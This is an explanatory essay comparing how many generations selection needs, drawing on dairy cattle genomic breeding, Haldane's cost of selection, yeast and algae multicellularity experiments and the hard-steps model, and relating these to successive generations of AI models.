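*Genomic selection for growth characteristics in Korean red pine* uses this form to compare ways of breeding trees. Selection by DNA takes an assumed 15 years per cycle, while selection based on how a tree's offspring grow takes 45. The faster method therefore produces more gain per year if its gain per generation is more than a third of the slower method's.

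### Dairy cattle on both clocks

Cattle breeders used to wait until a bull's daughters were producing milk before deciding whether to use the bull widely. With *genomic selection*, they predict a calf's merit from tens of thousands of DNA markers and can breed from it as soon as it matures. The United States released its first official genomic evaluations in January 2009.

Wiggans and Carrillo (2022), in *Genomic selection in United States dairy cattle*, report the effect of genomic selection on net merit, an index of the lifetime profit expected from a cow's genes. Among marketed Holstein bulls, the index rose by $40 a year from 2005 to 2009 and by $85 a year after 2011. Over roughly the same period, according to *The effectiveness of genomic selection for milk production traits*, the average age of bulls' fathers fell from about 7 years to 3, and their mothers' from about 4 to 3. The gain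 per generation can be roughly estimated from these figures.

| | Before genomic selection | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gain in net merit per year | $40 | $85 |
| Average age of a bull's parents | 5.5 years | 3 years |
| Gain per generation | $220 | $255 |

The gain per year more than doubled, but the gain per generation rose by only about 16%. Wiggans and Carrillo likewise attribute the doubling mainly to shorter generations. *The Effect of Genomics*, from CDCB, the council that runs the American evaluations, also credits more accurate and stricter selection.

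Under genomic selection, three French dairy cattle breeds improved faster per year but less per generation. Doublet, Croiseau and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of genomic selection on genetic diversity and genetic gain*, found that annual gains in Holstein bulls rose by 33% while the generation interval halved, which implies a third less gain per generation. The same calculation gives a fall of about a tenth in the Montbéliarde and Normande breeds.

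A similar trade-off applies to AI releases. New numbered GPT versions now come out about six times as often as they did before GPT-5, so each needs to improve only about a sixth as much as before to maintain the same annual rate of improvement.

Cole, in *How genomics transformed intensive dairy genetic improvement*, expects cattle generation intervals to stay near their present level unless breeders adopt advanced laboratory methods, because bulls already become fathers almost as young as they can.

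Even the slower breeding of the twentieth century changed cows a great deal. *Genome changes due to artificial selection in U.S. Holstein cattle* reports that annual milk yield rose from 6,309 to 11,324 kilograms between 1964 and 2004, a gain of 79% in roughly seven generations of about five and a half years each. A University of Minnesota herd not selected for milk stayed at the 1964 level under the same management, which is good evidence that most of the gain was genetic. The selected cows also became less fertile, taking about 30 days longer to conceive by 2004.

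### Haldane's cost of selection

Breeders can choose strict selection, but a wild population has to replace every individual it loses. In 1957, Haldane asked how many deaths it takes for a better variant of a gene to replace the old one. Let carriers of the better variant leave 1 + s times as many offspring as the others, where s is the *selection coefficient*, and let p be their share of the population. Fruit of Preterition's *Selection As Noisy Channel*, a blog essay, gives a short derivation for small s:

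- The population falls short of what it would achieve if everyone carried the variant by about s(1 − p) per generation.
- The carriers' share rises by about sp(1 − p) per generation.
- Dividing the shortfall by the rise gives a cost of 1/p per unit of increase in p.

Adding up 1/p from the variant's starting share, p₀, to 1 gives the total:

cost = −ln p₀

The total number of deaths needed for a variant to spread through a population doesn't depend on the selection coefficient, because stronger selection causes more deaths in each generation but takes fewer generations. If one individual in 10,000 carries the variant at first, selection must remove 9.2 times as many individuals as the population contains, added up over all the generations.

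Animals have two copies of most genes, which raises the number of deaths needed for one substitution. Haldane's calculations usually gave 10 to 20 times the population size, and he took 30 as a representative figure to allow for harder cases. He also guessed that a species can spare about 10% of its reproductive capacity per generation for these deaths. Dividing 30 by 0.1 gives his estimate of 300 generations per substitution. At that rate, two species that differ in 1,000 genes would need 300,000 generations to diverge, and the GPT line's 17 steps would be about 6% of one substitution.

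Biologists have raised several objections to the figure of 300. Haldane compared each population with an ideal individual that had the best variant of every gene, but when many genes are changing at once, such an individual is unlikely to exist. Later versions of the argument avoid this problem by starting from how many more young a species produces than it needs to replace itself. They still give a limit, but not necessarily Haldane's 10%, and experiments with plants have found much larger shares of deaths due to selection. One death can also count towards several substitutions if the individuals that die are those with the worst combination of genes. And a variant that is already common needs few deaths to spread, since −ln p₀ is only 2.3 when it starts in a tenth of the population.

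For AI, the constraint behind Haldane's argument mostly disappears. A developer can reject 999 models out of 1,000 and copy the remaining one as often as it likes, whereas a cattle breeder who rejected 999 cows out of 1,000 would have almost no herd left. The developer is limited instead by the cost of making and testing candidates, which is low for a small change to an agent's code and very high for a full pretraining run.

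### Counting selection in bits

Another way to compare generations is to measure selection in *bits*. One bit of selection rules out half of the possibilities. Without selection, 1,000 candidates might each be equally likely to become the parent of the next generation. Keeping only the best one is log₂(1,000), or about 10, bits of selection, because 1,000 must be halved about ten times to leave one.

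*Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution* (Hledík, Barton and Tkačik, 2022) gives the same formula for the extreme case in which selection guarantees that one type out of N takes over. The formula is also Haldane's cost of selection in different units. For a type that starts at a frequency of 1 in 1,000, Haldane's cost is −ln(1/1,000), or about 6.9, and dividing by ln 2 converts this to about 10 bits.

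Selecting on many traits uses up bits quickly. Haldane illustrated this with the peppered moth, whose dark form replaced the pale one in polluted parts of England. If ten other independent traits had each been under selection strong enough to halve the survivors, only one moth in 1,024 would have been left. A developer that picks the best of 1,000 models could likewise halve the candidates about ten times, once for honesty, once for coding and so on, before only one was left.

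Fifteen AI generations at 10 bits each come to 150 bits. The *Hamlet* line in Dawkins's weasel program takes 133 bits to specify, so 150 bits of perfectly efficient selection could pick it out. Actual selection is less efficient. If Dawkins's program had made 1,000 copies per generation, its 43 generations would have delivered up to 430 bits of selection to gain those 133 bits.

At the dilution Lenski uses, bacteria that gained one bit per generation could gain about 20,000 bits in the 8.5 years since GPT-1, more than 130 times the figure for AI. To match that in 15 generations, a developer would need about 1,370 bits per generation. Selecting from a million candidates gives only 20 bits, so no practical number of candidates would be enough.

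The assumed figure of 1,000 candidates may be too high, because developers can afford many small trial runs but few complete frontier models. If they chose among only four complete models in each generation, 15 generations would give 30 bits.

### Why sex speeds up selection

The figure of one bit for bacteria comes from the physicist David MacKay, who compared reproduction with and without sex. In his model, each gene in a genome is either right or wrong, and fitness is the number of right genes. The fitter half of the offspring survive in each generation. If new variants come only from mutation, the population gains at most about one bit per generation.

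With sex, the gain can be of the order of √G bits. Suppose G is 10,000 and each gene in each individual has a 50% chance of being right. The average individual has 5,000 right genes, with a standard deviation of 50. Keeping the better half raises the average by about 0.8 standard deviations, or 40 genes. Mating then shuffles the survivors' genes and produces new individuals well above and below the new average, so selection can raise the average by nearly as much again. Correcting the 5,000 wrong genes takes a few hundred generations at MacKay's rate with sex, compared with 5,000 generations at one gene per generation.

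*Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* applied a limit of one bit per generation to mammals too, but an addendum reports that a simulation did not match that limit. A later summary, *Speed Limit and Complexity Bound For Evolution*, explains the faster rate with the same square root.

MacKay's result depends on each gene contributing independently to fitness. In real organisms, many genes work only in combination, and mating breaks up good combinations as well as bad ones. His √G is therefore an optimistic estimate for animals.

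Nor is one bit a universal limit. Hledík and colleagues prove a more general one:

information gained per generation ≤ k × N × C

N is the population size, and k is 1 for asexual reproduction and 2 when selection acts on both parents. C measures how much fitness varies between individuals. With a population of 10,000, two parents and a C of only 0.03, the bound is 600 bits per generation. At that rate, selection could specify a tenth of the human genome in about a million generations. Hledík and colleagues think it unlikely that this happened, partly because selection in nature is sometimes strong and sometimes changes direction.

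In their analysis, weak selection spread across many genes is the most efficient kind, yielding up to N bits per unit of C. Selection so strong that one individual takes over in a single generation yields one bit per unit. Picking one winner out of 1,000 is the inefficient kind, because it discards whatever the other 999 did better. Developers can recover some of this by merging models or borrowing parts, as the Mendel Gödel Machine does between lineages of agents. But to gain close to √G bits per generation, they would have to recombine a large and varied population every generation, and nobody develops frontier models that way.

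### What the bits leave out

Bits measure how far selection narrows the possibilities, whether or not the result matters. Choosing the friendliest of 1,000 models takes about 10 bits of selection, and so does choosing the one that uses the fewest commas.

The amount of improvement depends on how much the candidates differ and on how well the test identifies the better ones. For the second factor, breeders use a version of their equation that *Genetic parameters and genomic prediction accuracy for piling behaviour* applies to hens that crowd dangerously on top of each other:

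R = iρσ_A

Here i is the selection intensity, or how many standard deviations above average the selected individuals score on the measure used. ρ is the accuracy, or the correlation between that measure and true genetic merit, and σ_A is the standard deviation of genetic merit. If scores follow a bell curve, the top scorer in a group has the following average lead over the mean.

| Candidates | Bits from keeping the best | Lead of the best, in standard deviations |
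| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 3.3 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 6.6 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 19.9 | 4.9 |

Testing 1,000 candidates instead of 10 only about doubles the best candidate's lead over the average. A poor test can cancel out this gain. If a benchmark has a correlation of 0.5 with the quality the developer wants, the top scorer among 1,000 models is about 1.6 standard deviations above average in that quality. A perfect test would achieve almost the same with 10 models.

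The count also leaves out how good the candidates are before selection begins. Finding a helpful change takes 6.6 bits of selection if 1% of random mutations help, but only 2.9 bits if 13% of designed changes help, which is Spiro's uncertain figure for AI. Engineers' knowledge replaces some of the selection that would otherwise be needed, and the total of 150 bits doesn't include that knowledge.

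The bit count's largest omission is information learned from data. If DeepSeek's V3 had learned a thousandth of a bit from each of its 14.8 trillion training tokens, the total would be about 15 billion bits, or 100 million times as much as 15 generations of choosing the best of 1,000. The bit count is therefore a poor measure of what an AI model knows or can do. It is better suited to estimating how far selection between models could have shaped traits that came from neither the data nor the developers.

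Much of the selection on organisms also only preserves what earlier generations gained, because most mutations that affect fitness are harmful and selection has to keep removing them. Software can be copied without errors, so an AI lineage does not need this kind of selection as long as it keeps the same weights. A new pretraining run creates a similar need, because the developer has to check that the new model has not lost abilities or safeguards that the old one had.

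### Population size and chance

One of the two ways a large population helps selection is by supplying new variants, which identical copies of an AI model don't do. Each of Lenski's flasks grows about 500 million new bacteria a day. If one cell division in 2,500 produces a mutation, which is roughly the normal rate for *E. coli*, each flask gets about 200,000 new mutations daily.

A larger population also makes selection less subject to chance. Some individuals leave more offspring than others through luck alone, and the resulting random change in a population is called *genetic drift*. Its strength depends on the *effective population size*, Ne, the size of an idealised population in which chance would matter as much as in the real one. Ne can be far below the number of individuals. If 25 bulls fathered the calves of a million cows, the standard formula for unequal numbers of males and females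 would give an Ne of about 100.

When a variant has a share q of the population, drift moves that share up or down in one generation with a typical size of

√(q(1 − q) / Ne)

A small advantage can still spread in the long run if the population is large. As a rule of thumb, drift outweighs selection when the advantage, s, is below about 1/Ne, where Ne is the effective population size. Selection can therefore act on an advantage of a few hundredths of a percent in a population of 10,000, but has little effect on advantages under about 20% in a population of five.

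Only a few AI lineages compete at the frontier. If there were five of equal initial size, and one had an advantage of 5% per generation, Kimura's formula gives it about a 24% chance of eventually replacing the others, compared with 20% if it had no advantage. In a population of a million, a type with the same advantage and starting share would be almost certain to replace the others.

The formula is only a loose guide to companies, which do not reproduce by random sampling. But luck plainly affects them, through factors such as chip supplies, court rulings and the timing of a rival's launch. So if one company's models become more common over a few generations, that is weak evidence that selection favoured any particular trait of those models.

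This kind of drift affects selection inside a company less. A developer that compares 1,000 candidates on a reliable test can detect a small difference between them and use the better version for every copy in the next release. Selection can therefore work with few lineages in the breeder scenario, whereas chance would have much more influence in an ecosystem scenario with the same number.

### Foxes, maize and the limits of existing variation

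In the best-known example of fast selection by breeders, the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes for tameness in Siberia in 1959. The staff tested how each young fox reacted to people and usually bred from no more than about 5% of the males and 20% of the females. By the tenth generation, 18% of the pups belonged to an "elite" class that sought human contact and whimpered for attention like dogs. That share reached 35% by the twentieth generation and 70% to 80% after 30 to 35 generations.

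The breeder's equation accounts for this speed. Parents chosen that strictly are about 1.7 standard deviations above average, and the researchers estimate the heritability of the foxes' response to people at about 0.35. Multiplying the two gives an expected response of 0.6 standard deviations per generation, or 0.6 haldanes, which is three times the rate Gingerich considers typical of a single generation. Choosing one male in 20 takes 4.3 bits, so the choice of fathers alone takes about 150 bits over 35 generations, about as many as 15 AI generations with 1,000 candidates each.

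The founding foxes, however, came from fur farms, and their stock traced back to Canadian farms that had been breeding foxes since the late nineteenth century. A few were already fairly calm around people, and selection made that tendency much stronger and more common.

A maize experiment at the University of Illinois shows how far selection on existing variation can change a trait. It began in 1896 with 163 ears whose kernels contained about 5% oil on average. In one line the researchers always planted seed from the ears with the most oil, and in another from those with the least. After about 100 generations, the high line had reached roughly 20% oil, far more than any of the original ears contained.

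This was possible because dozens of genes affect oil content, each by a small amount. No founding plant had all the variants that raise it, but mating brought more of them together in every generation. New mutations probably helped as well. When the researchers reversed the direction of selection in part of each line after about 50 generations, the oil content moved back, so the lines still contained useful variation. Oil content in the low line eventually stopped falling because the kernels had almost no oil left.

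Small populations run out of variation sooner. The geneticist Alan Robertson showed in 1960 that, without new mutations, the total response to selection cannot exceed about 2Ne times the response in the first generation, where Ne is the effective population size. Breeders could get at most 200 times the first generation's gain with an Ne of 100, but only ten times with an Ne of five, and half of that smaller total would come within about seven generations. Stricter selection makes the early gains larger but lowers Ne, because fewer parents contribute to each generation.

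Even strict selection achieves nothing without heritable variation. In the early 1900s, the Danish botanist Wilhelm Johannsen sorted beans from highly inbred plants by size and planted the largest and smallest separately. Their offspring were the same size on average, because the differences between the beans came from growing conditions, not genes. Similarly, a developer that picks the most successful of a million identical copies of a model doesn't improve the next generation, because the differences in the copies' success don't come from the model itself.

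## How many generations evolutionary transitions needed

Belyaev's foxes and the Illinois maize changed a great deal within about 100 generations, but they remained foxes and maize. A major transition, in which separate units become parts of a new individual, is a much larger change, so one would naturally expect it to take millions of generations. Fossils seem to support this, because far more than a million generations passed before the first eukaryotic cells appeared, and again before the first animals.

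### Counting generations from fossils

*A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life*, by Mills and colleagues, dates the earliest reported chemical traces of life to about 3.7 billion years ago and the oldest eukaryote fossils to about 1.65 billion years ago. Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, places the first large animals about 60 million years before the Cambrian, or roughly 600 million years ago.

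Nobody knows how often ancient microbes divided, but living bacteria give a rough guide. Gibson, Wilson and colleagues (2018), in *The distribution of bacterial doubling times in the wild*, estimated how often bacteria divide in nature by comparing two mutation rates:

hours per generation = 8,760 × mutations per generation / mutations per year

*E. coli* gains about 2.54 × 10⁻¹⁰ mutations per DNA site per generation in the laboratory and 1.44 × 10⁻⁷ per site per year in the wild. Dividing the first rate by the second and multiplying by 8,760, the number of hours in a year, gives about 15 hours per division in nature, although *E. coli* can divide every 20 minutes in the laboratory. The median across all bacteria is about 7 hours, and most species fall between 1 and 100 hours. In poor soils a division can take several weeks, according to *Detecting rare gene transfer events in bacterial populations*.

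The table uses these figures for the microbes that came before eukaryotes. For the single-celled ancestors of animals, it uses an assumed range of one division a month to five a day. The upper figure is about the pace of yeast in the laboratory.

| Interval | Length | Fast | Middle | Slow |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First traces of life to first eukaryote fossils | 2.05 billion years | 18 trillion generations (1 hour each) | 2.6 trillion (7 hours) | 180 billion (100 hours) |
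| First eukaryote fossils to first large animals | 1.05 billion years | 1.9 trillion (five a day) | 380 billion (one a day) | 13 billion (one a month) |

The dates are also uncertain. The last common ancestor of living eukaryotes may have lived hundreds of millions of years before or after the oldest eukaryote fossils. But this affects the counts much less than generation times do, which are uncertain by a factor of a hundred. Even the lowest count in the table is 13 billion generations.

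### Why the wait before an event is not the time it needed

Before a transition, a lineage may spend most of its history under selection for other traits, or in an environment where the new form could not survive. The transition may then happen quickly. A million generations of 7 hours each last only 800 years. The date of the oldest eukaryote fossils is uncertain by about 40 million years, long enough for 50 billion such generations, so the fossils cannot show whether the transition took a million generations or a billion.

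The wait on Earth could also have been far shorter than average if a transition depends on a very rare accident. In Lenski's experiment, one of twelve flasks of bacteria evolved the ability to feed on citrate, after about 31,000 generations. Someone who knew only about that flask would conclude that the ability takes about that many generations to evolve, although the bacteria in the other eleven went through just as many without evolving it.

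Experiments avoid much of this difficulty, because researchers know when selection began and can run the same selection on several populations at once.

### Clusters of yeast within weeks

*Origins of multicellular evolvability in snowflake yeast* (Ratcliff, Fankhauser and colleagues, 2015) describes an experiment on ten populations of brewer's yeast, which normally lives as single cells. Every day the researchers let the yeast settle through liquid and carried over the part that sank fastest to the next round. Clumps of cells sink faster than single cells, so this favoured yeast that formed clumps.

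Branching clusters called *snowflake yeast* displaced the single cells in all ten populations within 60 daily transfers. The earliest clusters appeared within 7 days, or about 35 generations, only twice the number of steps in the GPT line.

Clusters could appear this quickly because a single mutation can produce them. The gene *ACE2* switches on other genes that separate a new cell from its mother. When a mutation disables *ACE2*, the cells stay attached and the cluster grows like a branching tree. Ratcliff and colleagues produced snowflakes by deleting the gene from ordinary yeast, and turned an evolved snowflake back into single cells by giving it a working copy.

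The clusters also reproduce without any further adaptation. As a cluster grows, its cells press against each other until a connection snaps and a branch breaks off. All the cells in that branch descend from the one at its base, so they are nearly identical genetically. This makes the clusters well suited to selection. The size at which they reproduce has a heritability of 0.84, a figure that includes all genetic effects because clones inherit all of them.

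*Synergistic cooperation promotes multicellular performance and unicellular free-rider persistence* reports the same kind of selection on another yeast, *Kluyveromyces lactis*, a dairy species whose ancestors separated from those of brewer's yeast about 100 million years ago. Clusters evolved in this species too, appearing in all ten populations by the tenth round of selection, after about 70 generations. Wang, Driscoll and Travisano (2024), in *Genomic sequencing reveals convergent adaptation during experimental evolution in two budding yeast*, traced the clusters to mutations in either *ACE2* or another gene, *AIM44*.

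### What 3,000 generations added

These first clusters were microscopic. In *De novo evolution of macroscopic multicellularity*, Bozdag, Zamani-Dahaj and colleagues (2023) tested how much larger clusters could become. They deleted *ACE2* from yeast, then selected for fast settling once a day for 600 days, or about 3,000 generations, requiring faster settling as the yeast improved.

In the five populations that grew without using oxygen, the average cluster's radius rose from 16 to 434 micrometres. Its volume increased 20,000-fold, and its cell count rose from about 100 to about 450,000. The largest clusters were over a millimetre across. When Bozdag and colleagues mixed the evolved yeast with its ancestor in roughly equal amounts, the evolved type made up 99.9% of the mixture after three days of growth and settling.

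The larger clusters needed a new way to hold together. The cells evolved from nearly round to long and thin, which at first reduced the pressure inside a cluster. Later, the long branches wrapped around each other, so a cluster could stay in one piece even after some connections broke. The clusters went from weaker than gelatin to about as tough as wood.

A 20,000-fold increase in volume over 3,000 generations averages only about 0.33% per generation. The total became so large because selection never changed direction, whereas much of the change in Gingerich's fossil lineages cancels out.

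The figure of 3,000 counts cell divisions. Selection for size happened once a day, so the clusters went through only 600 rounds of selection. That may be the fairer number to compare with AI releases, where each generation involves one main round of selection. It is still about 35 times the GPT line's 17 steps.

Bozdag and colleagues also produced clusters visible to the naked eye by deleting three more genes from the ancestral snowflake yeast. They chose genes that affect cell shape and the connections between cells. Two of the three had also mutated in the evolved yeast. Once researchers knew roughly what to change, a few edits could do much of what had taken selection thousands of generations.

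### The same selection with different amounts of oxygen

If the number of generations determined the outcome, populations under the same selection for the same number of generations should end up alike. In *Oxygen suppression of macroscopic multicellularity*, Bozdag, Libby and colleagues (2021) tested this with 20 populations of snowflake yeast. All had 145 daily rounds of selection for size, or about 812 generations, but they differed in how they used oxygen and how much was available.

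| Yeast | Oxygen, compared with today's atmosphere | Increase in average cluster size |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cannot use oxygen | None used | 93% |
| Must use oxygen | 72% | 97% |
| Must use oxygen | About 24% | 9% (could be chance) |
| Can grow with or without it | About 25% | 37% |

Oxygen reaches only the outer layers of a cluster. When it is scarce, cells deep inside a large cluster cannot use it and grow more slowly, so the disadvantage of being large can outweigh the benefit of sinking quickly. Yeast that doesn't use oxygen avoids this disadvantage, and plentiful oxygen reduces it.

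To confirm the explanation, the researchers engineered large and small clusters that were otherwise nearly identical and had them compete. The large clusters won when the yeast used no oxygen or had plenty, with a daily selection coefficient of about 0.25. At intermediate oxygen levels, the small clusters won by a slightly wider margin, even though selection for rapid settling continued.

The 600-day experiment also included ten populations that could use oxygen, and their clusters were still microscopic even after 3,000 generations. In *Proteostatic tuning underpins the evolution of novel multicellular traits*, Montrose, Lac and colleagues (2024) found that one of these oxygen-using strains lacked the change in protein levels that made cells longer in the large clusters.

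It is unclear how far this applies to the origin of animals. Mills and colleagues point out that the single-celled ancestors of animals probably had whip-like tails, which yeast lacks. Small groups of these cells might have drawn oxygen-rich water towards themselves by beating their tails together. Large yeast clusters move liquid more crudely. *Metabolically driven flows enable exponential growth in macroscopic multicellular yeast* reports that their metabolism changes the density of the surrounding liquid enough to create currents, which carry nutrients to the inner cells without the yeast having to evolve a circulatory system.

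### Clusters that stay together and clumps that form anew

How groups form can matter as much as how long selection lasts. In *Evolutionary consequences of nascent multicellular life cycles*, Pentz, MacGillivray and colleagues (2023) compared snowflake yeast with *floc yeast*, whose cells live separately but have sticky surfaces and clump together. They put 20 populations of each type through the same daily selection for 24 weeks, or about 700 generations.

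Floc yeast evolved much further in settling speed, ending up 12 times as fast as its ancestor, compared with 1.3 times for snowflake yeast. But the result was different when evolved yeast competed directly against its ancestor.

| Type | Advantage while growing | Advantage while settling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Snowflake | 5.5% | 28% |
| Floc | 24% | 3% (could be chance) |

Floc yeast mostly became better at multiplying as single cells. When it competed with its ancestor, both kinds of cell joined the same clumps and sank together, so the ancestor also benefited from the evolved cells' stickiness. Each snowflake cluster consisted of close relatives, so only they shared the benefit of clustering.

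Ratcliff and colleagues calculated how much this mixing weakens selection on groups. Suppose half the cells in a group of 16 carry a useful mutation, and the group produces offspring groups from random samples of up to eight cells. Only 0.6% of the offspring groups will consist entirely of mutants. In a snowflake cluster, mutants end up in clusters of their own as branches break off, so selection can act on the differences between those clusters and the rest.

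Natural lineages allow the same comparison over a much longer period. Complex multicellular life has evolved in animals, plants, fungi, red algae and brown algae, all of which develop from cells that stay together. The slime mould *Dictyostelium* forms bodies by gathering separate cells, and Ratcliff and colleagues describe it as stuck partway to multicellularity after more than 400 million years. At an assumed one division a day, that is about 146 billion cell generations. These examples do not prove that clumping caused the difference, since the lineages also live in different environments, but the yeast experiment removes the environmental difference and supports the same explanation.

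### Algae under attack

Selection by sinking speed is artificial, but predators have eaten single cells for a very long time. In *De novo origins of multicellularity in response to predation*, Herron, Borin and colleagues (2019) kept five populations of the single-celled green alga *Chlamydomonas reinhardtii* with *Paramecium*, a microbe that filters small prey from the water. After 50 weeks, or about 750 generations, multicellular algae had evolved in two of these five populations and in none of the three kept without predators.

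In the most strongly multicellular strains, offspring usually began as groups of only 4, 8 or 16 cells. But multicellularity was hereditary, and the strains kept it for four years without predators. In a separate test with another predator, a rotifer, single-celled strains suffered about 2.5 times as much predation as multicellular ones.

Chance evidently mattered, since three of the five populations went through the same 750 generations without becoming multicellular. Herron and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which only one of ten *Chlamydomonas* populations formed groups under selection for settling. Another alga, *Chlorella*, had formed groups within 100 generations under predation. Across the experiments, simple multicellularity took from a few dozen to several hundred generations to evolve, and some populations did not evolve it.

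### How far the experiments fall short

None of these organisms is close to being an animal. Even the largest yeast clusters have essentially one kind of cell, with no tissues, organs or coordinated development. Animals have tens or hundreds of kinds of cell, most of which no longer reproduce independently. The experiments provide no estimate of how many generations it takes to evolve that complexity.

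Yeast and algae also began with much that had already evolved. Both are eukaryotes, so the experiments started after the transition to complex cells. Yeast may also have inherited some machinery for living in groups. According to *Genetic and environmental determinants of multicellular-like phenotypes in fission yeast*, the common ancestor of brewer's yeast and fission yeast was probably multicellular 330 to 420 million years ago, and its descendants later became mostly single-celled. *Chlamydomonas* has no known multicellular ancestor, but ordinary strains form temporary groups under stress. Herron and colleagues suggest that evolution may only have needed to make this response permanent.

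As the yeast clusters later grew larger, selection again adjusted existing cell machinery, which is much easier than building new machinery. Montrose and colleagues found that the evolved cells had about 40% less Hsp90, an ancient protein that helps other proteins fold. With less of it, cells divided later and became longer. Restoring Hsp90 to its earlier level made clusters 3.7 times smaller on average.

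In the yeast experiments, researchers selected for large size every day and discarded the rest. Natural environments rarely select so consistently. But multicellularity can spread without deliberate selection for size. *Constraints on the G1/S transition pathway may favor selection of multicellularity* reports that snowflake yeast lacking a second gene, *CLN3*, outcompeted single cells that also lacked *CLN3* over about 100 generations of ordinary growth and dilution. In that case, multicellularity spread as a side effect of faster or more efficient growth.

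### The case that conditions set the pace

If simple groups can evolve in weeks, there must be another reason animals took billions of years to appear. Mills and colleagues propose that the delay was mostly the time the planet took to change. They are arguing against the *hard-steps model*, which the physicist Brandon Carter introduced in 1983.

Carter noticed that humans appeared about halfway through the Sun's expected lifetime of 10 billion years. He saw no reason why the time intelligence takes to evolve should roughly match the lifetime of a star. If intelligence usually evolved quickly, humans should have found themselves on a much younger Earth. Carter concluded that intelligence usually takes far longer to evolve than a planet remains habitable, and that observers exist only on rare planets where one or more very improbable steps happened in time.

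The alternative is that humans evolved late because Earth became suitable for them late, and the best evidence for it is the history of oxygen. Earth's atmosphere had almost no oxygen until 2.4 to 2.2 billion years ago, and Mills and colleagues estimate that the eukaryotic cell needed between 0.001% and 0.4% of today's level. Eukaryotes therefore probably could not have evolved during the first half of Earth's history, however many generations of bacteria passed. Humans need more than half of today's level, which the atmosphere has maintained only for about the last 400 million years, or 9% of Earth's history.

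Supporters of hard steps reply that some innovations, such as the eukaryotic cell, seem to have happened only once. But an innovation can look unique because its other examples died out. About 100 million years ago, an amoeba called *Paulinella* took in photosynthetic bacteria and began turning them into parts of its own cell, independently of the much older event that gave plants their chloroplasts. Biologists know of only three photosynthetic *Paulinella* species. If they had lived and died out a billion years ago, they would probably have left no recognisable trace.

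The first lineage to succeed with an innovation can also prevent later ones from succeeding. Once cells that produce oxygen by photosynthesis had spread around the world, a less efficient newcomer would have had little chance against them. So an innovation might have only one surviving origin even if it was always likely to evolve.

Animals are a weaker example for this argument. Estimates of the oxygen they need run from about 0.1% to 1% of today's level, and the atmosphere may have passed that threshold hundreds of millions of years before animals appeared. Other conditions might explain the delay. During the Snowball Earth glaciations, cold made seawater more than three times as viscous, which would have made it harder for single cells to swim and feed. In *Experimental snowball earth viscosity drives the evolution of motile multicellularity*, Halling, Goodson and colleagues (2026) recreated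 this viscosity in the laboratory and found that it favoured multicellular groups that could swim.

Even a complete list of such conditions could explain only why a transition did not happen earlier, not how it happened or how likely it was once the conditions were right. Mills and colleagues call their model a testable alternative to hard steps and do not claim to have refuted the hard-steps idea.

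### The case that some steps were improbable

Watson accepts that the environment caused long delays and adds them to the hard-steps model. Suppose a planet stays habitable for a time *T*, and intelligent life requires *n* improbable steps, each possible only after the one before. After some steps, the planet needs time to change before the next can happen, and these delays add up to Δ. On the few planets where every step succeeds, the last one happens on average at

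average time of last step = (*nT* + Δ) / (*n* + 1)

Watson takes *T* to be about 5.7 billion years and places humans 80% of the way through, at about 4.6 billion. Without delays, four steps fit best. With delays of 1.5 billion years, two steps put humans at 4.3 billion years on average and three put them at 4.65 billion, so the best fit is between two and three. Watson counts the origin of humans as one step, which leaves only one or two in the distant past. The most likely are photosynthesis that produces oxygen and the eukaryotic cell.

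The formula does not include the probability of a step. Whether the chance of a eukaryotic cell evolving during Earth's habitable lifetime was one in a thousand or one in a billion, the average date on planets where it evolved in time would be almost the same. Observers can exist only on those planets, so we can infer very little from its date on Earth about how improbable it was. The trillions of generations before eukaryotes could be far more than the step needed under good conditions, as Mills and colleagues suggest, or far fewer than it would need on a typical planet.

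The model fits a number of steps to a single planet's history, and its predicted dates vary so widely that several numbers would fit. Watson concedes that eukaryotes appeared fairly soon after oxygen did, which would be less surprising if oxygen made them nearly inevitable. Biologists do not yet agree on how the eukaryotic cell formed, and none of the yeast or algae experiments tests that step. Observations of other planets might eventually help, since Mills and colleagues expect oxygen-rich atmospheres to be common on older Earth-like planets, while Watson expects them to be very rare.

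Both sides largely agree about simple multicellularity. Watson does not count complex multicellularity in general as a hard step because it evolved several times. Animals may be a special case.

### What this means for a lineage of 20 generations

If conditions set the pace, 20 generations could be enough for a simple first step. Snowflake yeast needed about 35 under strict selection in one direction, and a single mutation was enough. But on this view, the passing of generations alone is no reason to expect a transition. When oxygen was scarce, yeast selected for size barely got bigger in 812 generations, and a lineage whose conditions favoured separate individuals could reproduce indefinitely without becoming part of anything larger. Judging an AI lineage on this view would mean looking mainly at what selection rewards and what the lineage can already do, and giving much less weight to its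 age in generations.

In Watson's model, the expected wait for a hard step is longer than a planet's habitable lifetime. Earth's habitable lifetime is about 7 trillion bacterial generations, at 7 hours each. The chance of a hard step happening in any particular 20 generations would then be less than one in 350 billion, even with all the planet's microbes taking part. Over 3,000 generations, the yeast experiment's total, it would still be less than one in 2 billion.

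Those odds apply to random mutations and chance encounters between microbes. Designers who understood what a transition required could attempt it directly, as Bozdag and colleagues did when they deleted three genes to make large clusters. They knew what kind of cluster they wanted and which genes affected it. Nobody knows as much about how to make a eukaryotic cell from a bacterium and an archaeon.

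## Whether groups of AI agents have had any generations of their own

In a major evolutionary transition, generations can be counted for groups or for their members, and the two counts differ because groups and members reproduce at different rates. Suppose that every group of cells starts from a single cell, that its cells go through ten rounds of division, and that the group then releases single cells to found new groups. Over 3,000 cell generations, the groups go through only 300 generations.

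Selection can shape the group as a unit only over those 300 group generations. If a trait gives groups 1% more offspring groups than their rivals, it becomes about 20 times as common relative to the alternative after 300 group generations. If the cells divided 100 times per life cycle, the same 3,000 cell generations would contain only 30 group generations, and the trait's frequency relative to the alternative would rise by about 35%. If the groups never reproduced, some might outlast others, but copies of the successful groups would never replace the failed ones. The 17 steps of the GPT line are member generations, so they don't show whether groups of AI agents have had any generations.

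### Measuring cells and groups over the same time

Bourrat (2015) argues in *Levels, Time and Fitness in Evolutionary Transitions in Individuality* that fitness, or success in surviving and reproducing, only seems to pass from cells to the group during a transition, largely because researchers usually measure a cell's fitness over one cell division and a group's over its whole life cycle.

Bourrat imagines two types of simple organism with equally long life cycles. Type A turns most of its cells into reproductive cells early. Type B first makes more support cells, which gather resources but never reproduce, so it can grow for longer before it reproduces.

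| Measure | Type A | Type B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Offspring per cell, over one cell generation | 2 | 1.43 |
| Offspring per organism, over one life cycle | 3 | 4 |
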